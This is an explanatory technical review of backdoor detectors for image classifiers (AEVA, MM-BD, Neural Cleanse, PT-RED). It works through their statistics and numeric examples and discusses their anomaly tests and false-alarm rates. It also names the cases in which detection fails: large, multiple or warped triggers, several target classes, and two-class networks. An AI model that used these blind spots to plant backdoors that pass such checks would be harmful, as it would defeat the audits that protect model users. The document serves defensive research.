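### The extreme values AEVA compares

In both trigger inversion and AEVA, finding a successful change μ is not by itself a sign of a backdoor. Trigger inversion compares the sizes of the changes, while AEVA examines how each change is distributed over the picture. If the network responds to a small patch, the smallest change that reaches the target class alters the pixels where the patch belongs. For other classes, the change has to alter features of the pictured object, which are spread more widely.

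AEVA divides μ by its total size and takes the largest entry, which Guo and colleagues call the adversarial peak. A change spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture has a peak of 1/3,072, or about 0.0003. Spreading the change evenly over only a 4-by-4-pixel patch, which has 48 colour values, makes the peak 64 times as high, at 1/48 or about 0.02.

Guo and colleagues prove that the change concentrates in the trigger's area for a linear classifier, and on average for a kernel classifier, as the number of poisoned examples grows without limit. Neither proof covers deep networks, so they also tested a CIFAR-10 network with a 4 by 4 trigger. The change again concentrated in the trigger's area, but not for every picture. About 47% of the peaks for the attacked class were within the range of peaks for other classes.

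For this reason AEVA takes the highest peak over several pictures. If each picture independently has a 47% chance of an unremarkable peak, the chance that all six of six pictures do is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. The real chance may be higher, because pictures of the same class resemble one another and their peaks may not be independent. For each candidate target, AEVA adds up the highest peak from each of the other classes. A median-based outlier test then flags a candidate whose total is far above the rest.

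### How well AEVA worked

Guo and colleagues tested AEVA on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. For each dataset they trained 240 clean networks and 240 backdoored ones, 60 for each of four attacks. They counted a backdoored network as detected only if AEVA flagged the attacked class and no other.

| Dataset | BadNets patch | Blended patch | Clean-label attack | Invisible trigger | Clean networks passed |
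|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.3% | 100% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 96.7% | 100% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

Both kinds of patch were 4 by 4 pixels. AEVA did slightly worse than Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on Tiny ImageNet, which is a strong result because AEVA uses only class names, while Neural Cleanse had full access to the same networks. However, Guo and colleagues chose AEVA's alarm threshold using a separate set of clean and backdoored networks, which a defender with one suspect model does not have.

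AEVA works less well on larger triggers because the change is spread over more pixels, so no single entry stands out. On Tiny ImageNet, it gave the right answer for at least 71.7% of backdoored networks when the trigger was smaller than 14 by 14 pixels, but it could not identify the attacked class for large triggers. Accuracy also fell when several triggers had the same target, to 81.7% with two triggers and 48.3% with three. When Guo and colleagues replaced the highest entry with the sum of the five highest, these figures rose to 93.3% and 88.3%, without more false alarms. The weakness was partly in the choice of statistic, and a defender who considers the possibility of several triggers can adjust AEVA for it.

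Like Neural Cleanse, AEVA assumes that few classes are targets. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was at least 78.3% with fewer than three attacked classes, but with more, the outlier test failed. Although AEVA fits a separate change to each picture, it still assumes a universal trigger, because Guo and colleagues define a backdoor as working on arbitrary inputs. With a single-source attack, perhaps only one of the nine peaks that make up a CIFAR-10 total would be unusually high.

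Guo and colleagues defend the focus on small triggers by arguing that large ones are either visible or, if faint, easy to expose with noise. This argument does not cover warped triggers. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) tested AEVA on networks with WaNet's warps and found it did little better than guessing. B3D also failed, except on handwritten digits. Their own detector separated clean and backdoored networks perfectly, but it had the advantages of searching directly over the settings of WaNet's warping formula and using output probabilities. It also outperformed AEVA on patch and blended triggers in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. They attribute this partly to AEVA's searches getting stuck at changes that no small step improves, though better ones exist elsewhere.

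### Random and optimised probes

The share of random probes that a network assigns to a class estimates how much of the sampled space belongs to that class. *ProP* (2024), which adds noise at every layer, explicitly interprets its results as relative volumes. The defender chooses which space to sample. In *Model X-ray*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have the network classify a grid of points on a plane that passes through three clean pictures and extends well beyond them. In backdoored networks, the areas around the three pictures shrank and the target class covered much of the surrounding plane. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead sample the inputs to a network's last layers.

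All of these methods detect a backdoor only if the region of inputs that trigger it is large enough for random samples to hit. Suppose a backdoor responds to a white patch of 2 by 2 pixels in one corner, but only when all 12 of the patch's colour values are above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Uniform random noise meets this condition about once in a trillion images. Real networks often respond to weaker versions of a trigger too, which enlarges the region, but Guo and colleagues' noise test on 2 by 2 triggers shows that the region can still be too small to detect.

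An optimised probe can search for the region instead of landing in it by chance. If the target's score rises even slightly as the patch gets brighter, the search can follow that slope until the backdoor activates. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) gives a small example with a digit classifier whose backdoor target was 9. The network classified a random noise image as a 2, so the image alone did not reveal the backdoor. But a search starting from that image reached the same backdoor-related chain of neurons as a search starting from a real digit.

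The search works only if it has a slope to follow, and it can stop too early, as Popovic and colleagues argue AEVA does. It also finds extreme values in clean networks, so an extreme value is evidence of a backdoor only if it is higher than the same search would find for a clean class.

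## MM-BD: finding the largest margin each class can reach

MM-BD runs the same search on every class of a network and compares the results. For each class, it looks for the input that gives that class the largest margin, whether or not the input resembles a real picture. Wang and colleagues presented the method at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. With g_c(x) as the logit of class c for input x, the maximum margin statistic of class c is:

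M(c) = the largest value of g_c(x) − max g_k(x) over all permitted inputs x, where k runs over the classes other than c

Wang and colleagues hypothesise that in a backdoored network with target class t, M(t) is much larger than M(c) for every other class c, whatever form the trigger takes. The formula for M contains no mask, added pattern or warp, so the defender doesn't need to guess the embedding function.

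### Why a repeated trigger should produce a large margin

A trigger looks the same, or nearly the same, in every poisoned picture, while the features of an ordinary class vary. Pictures of birds, for example, show different species from different angles and distances and in different light, so no single pattern identifies them all. The trigger's consistency lets a network learn it from few examples and lets the trigger override the features of the source class. Wang and colleagues argue that this consistency also makes the network overfit to the trigger, which widens the target's margin in two ways. The trigger strongly activates neurons that raise the target's logit, which they call boosting, and it lowers the logits of the other classes, which they call suppression.

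A training step on a simple classifier shows how both can arise. Suppose a digit classifier has a single layer, so that each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the trigger is one white pixel in a corner that is otherwise always black. During training, the classifier gives a poisoned 7 a probability of 0.9 for class 7 and 0.08 for the target, class 4. A standard training step of size 0.1 raises the trigger pixel's weight for class 4 by 0.1 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.092 and lowers its weight for class 7 by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Clean pictures have the value 0 at that pixel, so only poisoned pictures change these weights, always in the same direction. The last layer of a deep network is updated by the same rule, with internal features in place of pixels, so the weights on a feature that responds only to the trigger should change in much the same way.

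Wang and colleagues argue that this account also covers sample-specific triggers, whose pixels differ from picture to picture, because these triggers still resemble one another in the network's internal features. They concede two cases in which a clean network could show the same symptom. In the first, a class's ordinary features hardly vary and can act as an intrinsic backdoor. Wang and colleagues regard telling these apart from planted backdoors as an open problem. The second is overfitting, which can occur when the training set has far more examples of one class than of the others.

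The second case raises a doubt about the explanation, since poisoning usually adds examples to the target class. To check, Wang and colleagues trained a network on a poisoned set with exactly 4,000 examples in each class, and the target's maximum margin still stood out clearly. They also tested the role of overfitting by training five backdoored networks with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can influence the weights. The maximum margins of all classes fell considerably, as expected if overfitting had contributed to them, but the target still stood out in all five networks. These networks classified only 58% of clean pictures correctly, compared with about 91% for ordinary training on the same data, so few people would have used them.

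A large maximum margin can also appear without a backdoor or any imbalance. Wang and colleagues trained a clean network with an extra reward for a large maximum margin in one class. Its accuracy was a normal 91.4%, and MM-BD flagged it as backdoored. An honest developer has no reason to add such a reward, but the result shows that the statistic measures a property that backdoor training tends to produce and other kinds of training can too.

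### An example with four pixels

Consider pictures with only four pixels, a, b, c and d, whose values lie between 0 and 1. A typical picture of class A has a = 1 and the rest at 0, and classes B and C have b and c as their bright pixels in the same way. Pixel d is the trigger. A clean classifier and a backdoored one with target C might have these logits:

| Class | Clean logit | Backdoored logit | Clean maximum margin | Backdoored maximum margin |
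|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4a | 4a − 2d | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4b | 4b − 2d | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4c | 4c + 6d | 4 | 12 |

The two classifiers give identical logits whenever d = 0, so no test on clean pictures can tell them apart. When d = 1 on a picture of class A, the backdoored classifier's logits are 2, −2 and 6, so it predicts C.

For class A, the best input in either classifier is a = 1 with everything else at 0, which gives a margin of 4. Brightening d would only help C. For class C in the backdoored classifier, the best input has c = 1 and d = 1. C's logit is then 10 and the other two are −2, so the margin is 12.

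The trigger contributes 8 of those 12 points, 6 from boosting and 2 from suppression. The other 4 come from pixel c, the ordinary feature of the class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) likewise describes the target's statistic as a combination of contributions from the trigger and from the class's intrinsic features. The input that reaches 12 is a picture of class C with the trigger on it. The attacker would never need to use this input, since the classifier already labels pictures of class C as C. The search can therefore find a margin that reveals the backdoor without reproducing the attack or separating the trigger from the class's own features.

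### The search

Finding the best input by hand is impossible for a deep network, so MM-BD uses projected gradient ascent. For each class c, the procedure is:

1. Create a starting image by drawing every colour value at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the margin of class c and its gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the margin.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the margin.
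4. Project the result back to a valid picture by setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the margin changes by less than one part in 100,000 from one step to the next.
6. Do all of this from 30 random starting images and keep the largest margin found.

The search for class C in the backdoored four-pixel classifier uses a step size of 0.1. At the start, A has the second-highest logit, so the gradient is −4 for a, 0 for b, 4 for c and 8 for d.

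| Step | a | b | c | d | Margin of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12.0 |

The first step takes d to 1.1, and the projection sets it back to 1. After that step A and B are tied for second place, so the search darkens a and then b. The trigger pixel has the steepest slope and reaches its limit first, although the procedure treats it like any other pixel. When the same search runs for class A, its first step takes d to 0, because brightening the trigger lowers A's logit and raises C's.

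A network with ten classes requires 300 such searches, and one with 200 classes requires 6,000. Because the search never starts from a picture of any class, the number of source classes makes no difference and MM-BD needs no clean pictures.

MM-BD does need the network's gradients, so unlike AEVA it cannot inspect a classifier that returns only class names. It also needs inputs that can change by small amounts, like pixel values. For discrete data such as text, Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the gradient search with another method, such as a genetic algorithm.

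The search produces one maximum margin per class. An anomaly test then computes a p-value for the largest one, using the other classes for comparison. If the test detects an anomaly, the defender learns the suspected target class but gets no estimate of the trigger, because the input that maximizes the margin mixes the trigger with other features that raise it.

### The argument for a margin of 2τ

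For linear classifiers, Wang and colleagues support the hypothesis with a short derivation. Each logit is a weighted sum of pixel values, and the attacker adds a fixed pattern v to pictures of source class s so that the classifier labels them t. The derivation assumes that after training, the classifier gives every training picture its training label with a margin of at least τ. For a picture x from the source class, this gives two inequalities:

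- With the trigger, the target leads: g_t(x + v) − g_s(x + v) ≥ τ
- Without the trigger, the source leads: g_s(x) − g_t(x) ≥ τ

In a linear classifier, g(x + v) = g(x) + g(v), so adding the two inequalities cancels every term that contains x and leaves:

g_t(v) − g_s(v) ≥ 2τ

The trigger has to overcome the source class's lead of τ and then give the target class a lead of τ, a total change of 2τ. In the four-pixel example, every clean picture has a margin of 4. A triggered picture of class A gives C a logit of 6 and A a logit of 2, so its margin is also 4, and τ = 4. The picture containing only the trigger, with d = 1 and the other pixels at 0, gives C a logit of 6 and A a logit of −2, a difference of 8, or 2τ.

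Wang and colleagues conclude that the lower bound on the target class's maximum margin is 2τ, compared with τ for ordinary training pictures. This conclusion is weaker than the hypothesis in several ways.

The inequality compares the target's logit with the source class's only, whereas a margin compares it with the highest logit among all the other classes. If the attack has a single source, some third class might have a higher logit than the target for the bare trigger, which would make the target's margin negative. In an all-to-one attack, every other class is a source, so the inequality holds for each of them and the bare trigger has a margin of at least 2τ.

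The bare trigger must also be a valid input. A chessboard pattern that brightens every second pixel by 3/255 is a valid, almost black picture, but a pattern that darkens pixels is invalid because it has negative values. A patch replaces pixels instead of adding to them, so the change it makes depends on the picture underneath, and there is no fixed v to isolate.

Linearity is the most important assumption. In any network, a trigger that turns a lead of τ for the source class into a lead of τ for the target class shifts the difference between their logits by 2τ. In a linear classifier, the trigger causes the same shift on a black background or a picture of the target class, so the maximum margin can rise above τ. A deep network could learn a trigger that works only in combination with features of the source class. The shift would still be 2τ on source pictures, but the maximum margin might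 not exceed τ.

Finally, the derivation sets no upper limit on the other classes' maximum margins. Suppose we change the example so that class A has a stronger ordinary feature, with a logit of 14a − 2d, and the attacker uses only B as the source class. Every clean picture still has a margin of at least 4, and a triggered picture of B is still classified as C with a margin of 4, so all the assumptions hold with τ = 4. The trigger alone still puts C ahead of B by 8. But A's maximum margin is now 14, compared with 12 for C, so the target no longer has the largest statistic.

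Yang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on MM-BD, give another linear argument that leaves the same gap. They write the weights of each class as a sum of its training pictures, each multiplied by a non-negative number, and the target's sum also includes a triggered picture. Among inputs of length 1, the largest logit a class can reach equals the length of its weight vector, and the triggered picture will usually make the target's vector longer. They state that another class with strong intrinsic features may match or exceed that length. Their formula leaves out suppression because it only adds pictures to a class's weights, while ordinary training also subtracts pictures of other classes.

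So the linear case explains why a backdoor tends to raise the target class's maximum margin, but experiments are needed to tell whether that margin exceeds every other class's.

### A network with two inputs

When a classifier takes only two input values, a computer can calculate the margin at every point of a fine grid and plot it as a landscape, without a search. Wang and colleagues did this for a three-class problem. They generated 500 training points per class, spreading each class over many small clusters to imitate the variety of real pictures. They made two poisoned training sets, one with 10 added backdoor points and one with 100, both with class 3 as the target, and trained a network with three hidden layers on each.

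| Backdoor points added | Share of the training set | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | about 91% | 92% |
| 100 | 6.3% | about 91% | 99% |

In both networks the landscape of class 3 had a far higher peak than those of classes 1 and 2. The peak stood out more with 100 backdoor points than with 10, which fits the idea that repetition causes it. The extra points helped the attacker by raising the success rate from 92% to 99%, but they also made the backdoor more conspicuous.

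The landscapes cover the whole area, so the high peak cannot depend on where a search started. The experiment also goes beyond the 2τ argument, because a three-layer network is not linear. But the experiment is small, with one network for each poisoning rate and no clean network for comparison. When 100 points were added, class 3 also had 20% more training examples than the others if all the added points carried its label. The balanced CIFAR-10 experiment is better evidence that imbalance does not cause the high peak. Two dimensions also leave little room for unusual peaks in the other classes, whereas a small colour picture has 3,072 dimensions.

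### Why MM-BD maximises the margin and not the logit

A simpler detector could maximize each class's logit and look for an outlier. In the backdoored four-pixel classifier, the largest logits are 4, 4 and 10, while the largest margins are 4, 4 and 12. The target, C, would still stand out, but by less, because its logit reflects only the boosting of C and not the suppression of A and B.

In a real network, suppression can be the larger effect. Wang and colleagues maximised only the "deer" logit in two CIFAR-10 networks, one clean and one backdoored with a one-pixel trigger and deer as the target class. The search did not try to lower the other classes' logits, yet they came out much lower in the backdoored network than in the clean one. This happened for the other classes generally, even though the attack had only one source class. They conclude that a detector based on logits alone could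 miss a backdoor if boosting is weak. The comparison covers only one network of each kind.

Another option is to maximise the logit and then calculate the margin at the resulting input. Wang and colleagues tried this on a clean network for TinyImageNet, whose classes include "plunger" and "drumstick", both objects with a stick-like handle. An input that maximised the plunger logit had a drumstick logit almost as high, so its margin was small. Many classes in this dataset have a close neighbour like this. A class without one gets a much larger margin, so it looks like an outlier and causes a false alarm.

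Two made-up logits show what goes wrong. Let h measure how much the input looks like a handle and r how much it looks like a rubber cup, both between 0 and 1. Suppose the plunger logit is 4h + 2r and the drumstick logit is 5h. Maximising the plunger logit sets both features to 1 and gives logits of 6 and 5, a margin of 1. Maximising the margin keeps the cup but removes the handle, because the handle raises the drumstick logit more than the plunger logit. The plunger logit falls to 2 and the drumstick logit to 0, so the margin doubles to 2. When Wang and colleagues maximised the margin directly, most TinyImageNet classes reached fairly large values, and the classes without neighbours no longer stood out.

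Maximising the logit also leaves part of the result to chance. In the four-pixel example, A's logit does not depend on b or c, so the search does not change them. If they start at 0.2 and 0.5, they stay there, and A's margin comes out as 2 instead of 4.

Yang and colleagues later compared the two objectives on CIFAR-10 networks. Both of their detectors add a penalty that steers the search away from each class's ordinary features, but one maximises the margin and the other the logit. For each of 19 attacks, they ran each detector five times on each of ten networks. The margin version identified the right target more often for 13 attacks and equally often for the other six. Its largest lead was 94% to 46%, for a one-pixel attack in which the attacker had also put the trigger on correctly labelled pictures from other classes. For seven attacks, it led by only 2 to 6 percentage points, or one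 to three runs out of 50.

Both versions raised false alarms in 4% of runs on clean networks, so these results support the argument about missed backdoors more than the one about false alarms. However, CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and Yang and colleagues did not report results for the logit version on TinyImageNet, where Wang and colleagues had found the problem with neighbouring classes.

### What gradient ascent can guarantee

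For a linear classifier, the margin is a weighted sum minus the largest of several weighted sums, so it is concave. Every local maximum is therefore also a global maximum, and gradient ascent with suitably small steps gets as close to the maximum as the defender likes from any starting image.

Gradient ascent may miss a class's largest margin, because a deep network's outputs can have many local maxima of different heights. The theorem that Wang and colleagues use to claim guaranteed convergence from any random starting image does not guarantee that MM-BD reaches even a local maximum. They argue that the space of images contains small regions where the logit function is convex and has a local maximum, and they apply a theorem about gradient descent on convex functions. But that theorem concerns the *minimum* of a convex function, which corresponds to the maximum of a concave one, and it requires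 the function to have this shape over the whole region being searched. A random image need not lie in a region with the right shape, and a gradient step can leave one.

Usually, the best one can hope to find on such a surface is a stationary point. The lecture notes *Projected Gradient Descent* (Ma, 2026) define this as a point where the gradient indicates no improvement in any permitted direction. Every local optimum is a stationary point, but a stationary point can also lie in a flat area far below the nearest peak. MM-BD's stopping rule does not distinguish between the two, because the margin stops changing in both cases.

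Flat areas can hide a backdoor that responds only to a nearly exact trigger. Suppose the trigger terms in the four-pixel example had no effect until d rose above 0.9. A search that starts below this value has no slope in d to follow, so it ends with a margin of 4 for class C, the same as for A and B. Each random start has a 10% chance of beginning above 0.9, so at least one of 30 starts will do so with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If the trigger had two pixels and both had to exceed 0.9, the probability would fall to 26%, and each further pixel would reduce it again. Repeated starts are therefore not enough for larger triggers unless there is also a slope that leads towards the trigger. MM-BD did detect most of the 3 by 3 patches that Wang and colleagues planted, so ordinary poisoning evidently tends to leave such a slope.

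A better search method would not remove the problem in general. Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output 0 for any negative input. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking whether such a network's output stays below a given value is coNP-hard, even with a single hidden layer and a single output. No efficient method can therefore do this for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result also applies to maximum margins, because the difference between the two logits of a two-class classifier is such an output. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) cites a proof that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network is NP-hard, and extends this to approximation within any multiplicative factor. These are worst-case results, and trained image classifiers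 may well be easier.

The best of 30 starts is therefore a lower bound on a class's true maximum margin, and MM-BD compares ten or more of these lower bounds. If they all fall short of the true maximums by similar amounts, the comparison still works. If the search gets stuck below the target class's maximum, MM-BD misses the backdoor. If the search finds an unusually high peak for one class of a clean network but misses similar peaks for the others, MM-BD raises a false alarm.

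Wang and colleagues report that neither the number of starts nor the stopping threshold is critical to detection accuracy. The starting images can still change the verdict on an individual network. When Yang and colleagues ran the original MM-BD on ten clean CIFAR-10 networks, five times each with different random seeds, it judged the network clean in 43 of the 50 runs (86%). Because 43 is not a multiple of five, at least one network must have received different verdicts with different seeds.

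## The anomaly test: deciding whether one class stands out

Trigger inversion and MM-BD's margin search both produce one number per class, such as the size of the smallest mask or the largest margin. A maximum margin of 45 may be ordinary for one network and extreme for another, so an unsupervised anomaly test compares each class's number with those of the network's other classes. This comparison relies on the assumption that clean classes produce similar numbers.

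### Neural Cleanse: distance from the median

Counting standard deviations from the mean is a simple way to measure how far a value lies from the others, but an outlier raises the standard deviation, so the outlier looks less extreme. Suppose Neural Cleanse finds masks of sizes 12, 58, 61, 66, 70, 74, 78, 83, 90 and 95 for ten classes. The standard deviation is 23.2, and the mask of size 12 is only 2.4 standard deviations below the mean. The other nine masks have a standard deviation of 12.7, and the mask of size 12 is about five standard deviations below their mean.

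In the Neural Cleanse paper, Wang and colleagues use medians, which one extreme value can hardly move. They find the median size, then the distance of each size from it, and then the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. The anomaly index of a class is:

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. In the example, the median is 72 and the MAD is 11, so the denominator is 16.3 and the mask of size 12 has an index of 3.7. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. It ignores unusually large masks, because they only mean that a class is hard to reach.

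The six backdoored networks in the Neural Cleanse paper had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean ones stayed below 2. Wang and colleagues equate the cut-off of 2 with 95% confidence. For a single class, that is about right or even cautious, since only 2.3% of values in a normal distribution lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. But the defender checks every class, so with ten clean classes the chance that at least one falls that far below the mean is about 21%, and with 43 it is 63%.

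For the network that recognises 1,283 people, the same calculation predicts about 29 false flags, and Neural Cleanse raised 23. This agreement may be partly luck, because the clean version of that network had no class above the cut-off, which would be almost impossible if mask sizes followed a normal distribution.

### MM-BD: a p-value for the largest margin

MM-BD takes its test from PT-RED and allows for the number of classes. With K classes, it works as follows:

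1. Set aside the largest maximum margin, r_max.
2. Fit a Gamma distribution to the other K − 1 margins. This is the null distribution, and H₀(r) is the share of it that lies at or below r.
3. Compute p = 1 − H₀(r_max)^(K − 1).
4. If p is below 0.05, flag the network and name the class with the largest margin as the suspected target.

A Gamma distribution covers only positive numbers and has a longer right tail. Wang and colleagues chose it because the maximum margins in their experiments were always positive. The exponent accounts for the number of chances a clean network has to produce a large value. If K − 1 independent margins come from the null distribution, the probability that all are at most r_max is H₀(r_max)^(K − 1), so p is the probability that at least one is larger.

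Suppose a network has ten classes, and the null distribution fitted to the nine smaller margins has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If the largest margin is 30, a single value from that distribution has a 1.3% chance of exceeding it. The chance that at least one of nine such values exceeds 30 is about 11%, so p is 0.11 and the network passes. If the largest margin is 45, p is about 0.00001 and MM-BD flags the network. The threshold for flagging this network is a largest margin of about 31.6.

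Very small p-values depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail, because nine margins around 20 give no direct information about how often a clean class reaches 45. A log-normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives p-values of 0.13 and 0.0001 for the two cases. The verdicts stay the same, but the second p-value becomes more than ten times as large.

Setting the suspect aside matters for the same reason that Neural Cleanse uses medians. When Xiang and colleagues fitted the null distribution to all the values in the PT-RED paper, including the suspects, detection of single-source attacks fell from 92% to 48% for four-pixel triggers and from 92% to 44% for chessboard patterns. For chessboard patterns with nine source classes, it fell from 100% to 52%.

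### How often the test flags clean networks

If the null distribution is right, the p-values of clean networks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% of them fall below 0.05. Two details of MM-BD's test raise the actual rate above 5%.

The first is the exponent, which is K − 1 even though the largest margin of a clean network is the largest of K values. With ten classes and a perfectly known null distribution, this raises the false positive rate from 5% to 1 − 0.95^(10/9), or about 5.5%. The increase is negligible even for ten classes and shrinks as the number of classes grows.

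The second detail has a much larger effect. In a clean network, the largest margin comes from the same distribution as the others, so setting it aside cuts off the right-hand end of the sample. Consider a clean network whose ten margins are typical of a Gamma distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4:

14.2, 16.0, 17.3, 18.3, 19.3, 20.2, 21.3, 22.5, 24.0, 26.5

Fitting a Gamma distribution to the first nine margins gives a mean of 19.2 and a standard deviation of only 3.0. Under this fit, the largest margin has a p-value of 0.11, compared with 0.44 under the true distribution, so an ordinary network comes fairly close to triggering an alarm.

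If the margins are normally distributed and the null distribution is a normal fitted in the same way, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would flag about 26% of clean networks with ten classes, 11% with 43 and 8% with 100. Real margins need not be normal, but the calculation shows how strongly the false-positive rate depends on the number of classes.

PT-RED's version of the test corrects for this. With ten classes, it has 90 values, one for each pair of source and target class. Each value is the reciprocal of the pattern's size, so suspicious pairs have large values. An attack with one target can involve up to nine pairs, so Xiang and colleagues set aside the nine largest values. They then fit a distribution to the remaining 81, treating its upper tail as unobserved so that the missing values don't make the distribution seem too narrow. They use the full count of 90 as the exponent.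 Wang and colleagues cite this test as the source of MM-BD's, but their description includes neither the correction for the unobserved tail nor the full count.

Even the corrected test was not well calibrated. At a threshold of 0.2, it should have flagged about five of the 25 clean networks in the PT-RED experiments, but the versions of PT-RED flagged between none and two. Xiang and colleagues explain that few of the clean values lay in the tail that the Gamma distribution predicted. Here the error led to fewer false alarms, but it may also have caused the detector to miss some attacks.

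For MM-BD on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report how the threshold affects both error rates:

| Threshold for p | Clean networks flagged | Backdoored networks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.3% | 91.3% |
| 0.02 | 11.3% | 88.0% |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 85.3% |
| 0.005 | 0% | 82.3% |

The false positive rate is more than twice the nominal rate at a significance level of 0.05 and more than six times the nominal rate at 0.01. The main results give a rate of 13.3% at 0.05, or four of 30 clean networks. The 11.3% in the table is probably an error, since no whole number of networks out of 30 gives that rate.

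A threshold of 0.005 removed all the false alarms but missed 27 more of the 300 backdoored networks than a threshold of 0.05 did. Zero false alarms among 30 networks is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 10%. A defender with a single suspect network cannot make this comparison, so they have to choose a threshold without knowing its real false alarm rate.

Wang and colleagues attribute the excess false positives to having only nine margins for estimating the null distribution. MM-BD flagged none of 30 clean networks on CIFAR-100, which fits this explanation. Xiang and colleagues had also criticised Neural Cleanse for comparing a suspect class with only nine others, while PT-RED uses 81 values. MM-BD, which some of the same researchers developed, again uses only nine. The MM-BD paper's conference reviewers raised concerns about the method's high false positive rate on datasets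 with few classes, and Wang and colleagues accepted the review.

### Clean networks in which one class really is unusual

Better calibration would not prevent every false alarm, because one class of a clean network can differ from the rest for reasons unrelated to an attack.

An imbalanced training set can make one class stand out even in a clean network. Wang and colleagues trained clean networks on 1,000 pictures from each of nine CIFAR-10 classes and a larger number of truck pictures. MM-BD tolerated a moderate surplus of trucks but raised false alarms when the surplus was severe. For their backdoored network trained on balanced classes, the p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, far below the threshold.

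They also suggest that imbalance is why MM-BD flagged 10% of clean networks for GTSRB, a set of pictures of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They had expected fewer false alarms than on CIFAR-10 because GTSRB has more classes. However, the calculation for normal margins gives a false-alarm rate of about 11% for 43 classes even when the training set is balanced, so the narrow null distribution alone could explain these false alarms.

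Intrinsic backdoors can also cause false alarms. In tests on networks that classify point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in three dimensions, MM-BD detected seven of ten backdoored networks and flagged two of ten clean ones. The planted trigger was a small cluster of extra points, such as a ball carried by a pedestrian. On spoken commands, MM-BD classified all 20 networks correctly. Wang and colleagues suspect intrinsic backdoors in the point cloud networks, and earlier work had found them in such classifiers. With ten networks in each group, though, part of the difference could be chance.

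Similar classes cause a related problem for PT-RED. If a network already mistakes some automobiles for trucks, a smaller pattern is enough to raise the share of misclassified automobiles to 80%. Xiang and colleagues therefore estimate how large a pattern would have produced the existing confusion and add that to the size of the pattern they found. This correction raised detection of four-pixel attacks from 92% to 96%, still with no false alarms on the 25 clean networks. They point out that two classes can be very similar even though the network rarely confuses them, and the correction doesn't help with such pairs.

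The most extreme case is the clean network that Wang and colleagues trained to have one large margin. Its p-value was 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, smaller than the 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ of the backdoored network with balanced classes. With any threshold low enough to avoid flagging the clean network, the test would also miss the backdoored one.

### When there are too few clean classes

The anomaly test can also fail if several classes are targets, because MM-BD sets aside only one class. The other targets remain in the sample and widen the null distribution. In the ten margins listed earlier, replacing the largest with 45 gives a p-value of about one in a billion. If the two largest become 44 and 45, the p-value is 0.03, barely low enough for an alarm. If the three largest become 43, 44 and 45, it is 0.23 and MM-BD raises no alarm.

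An all-to-all attack may leave no outlier, and Wang and colleagues call unsupervised anomaly detection ill-posed in this case. They found that target classes still tend to have larger maximum margins than clean classes. They compared ten clean CIFAR-10 networks with ten in which each class was the target of one other class. About 99% of the target classes exceeded the threshold, averaged over thresholds that flag up to 25% of clean classes. A defender could use such a threshold, but setting it requires clean networks or other knowledge of what margins are normal for the task.

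In this experiment, each pair of classes had its own trigger patch. The result may not hold for the original all-to-all attack of Gu and colleagues, in which all classes share one trigger. A network trained under that attack has to combine the trigger with the features of the digit, because the trigger alone doesn't indicate a particular class. Training may therefore be less likely to produce a large margin for each target.

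With only two classes, the test cannot show whether one stands out. Setting aside the larger margin leaves one value, which is not enough to estimate spread. The index that Neural Cleanse uses also fails. The median of two mask sizes lies halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it, and the MAD equals that distance. The index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, and never reaches the threshold of 2. Many practical classifiers have only two classes, such as those used to detect a disease.

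### Expected transferability: judging each class alone

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) describes a test that uses a measurement with a natural threshold, so it doesn't need to compare classes. Suppose a network sorts pictures into classes A and B. The defender takes a picture from A, finds the smallest added pattern that makes the network classify it as B, and adds the same pattern to another picture from A. In a clean network, the pattern usually depends on details of the first picture and has no effect on the second. If B is the target of a backdoor with a faint trigger, the smallest pattern for either picture is likely to resemble the trigger, so it should work on both.

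The expected transferability, or ET, is the probability that a pattern found for one random picture from A also works on another. Several different patterns can be almost equally small, so the second picture counts if any of them works on it. For two random pictures, the patterns can transfer in both directions, in one direction or in neither. A pair that transfers in one direction contributes half as much as a pair that transfers in both, which gives:

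ET = ½ + ½ × (P_both − P_neither)

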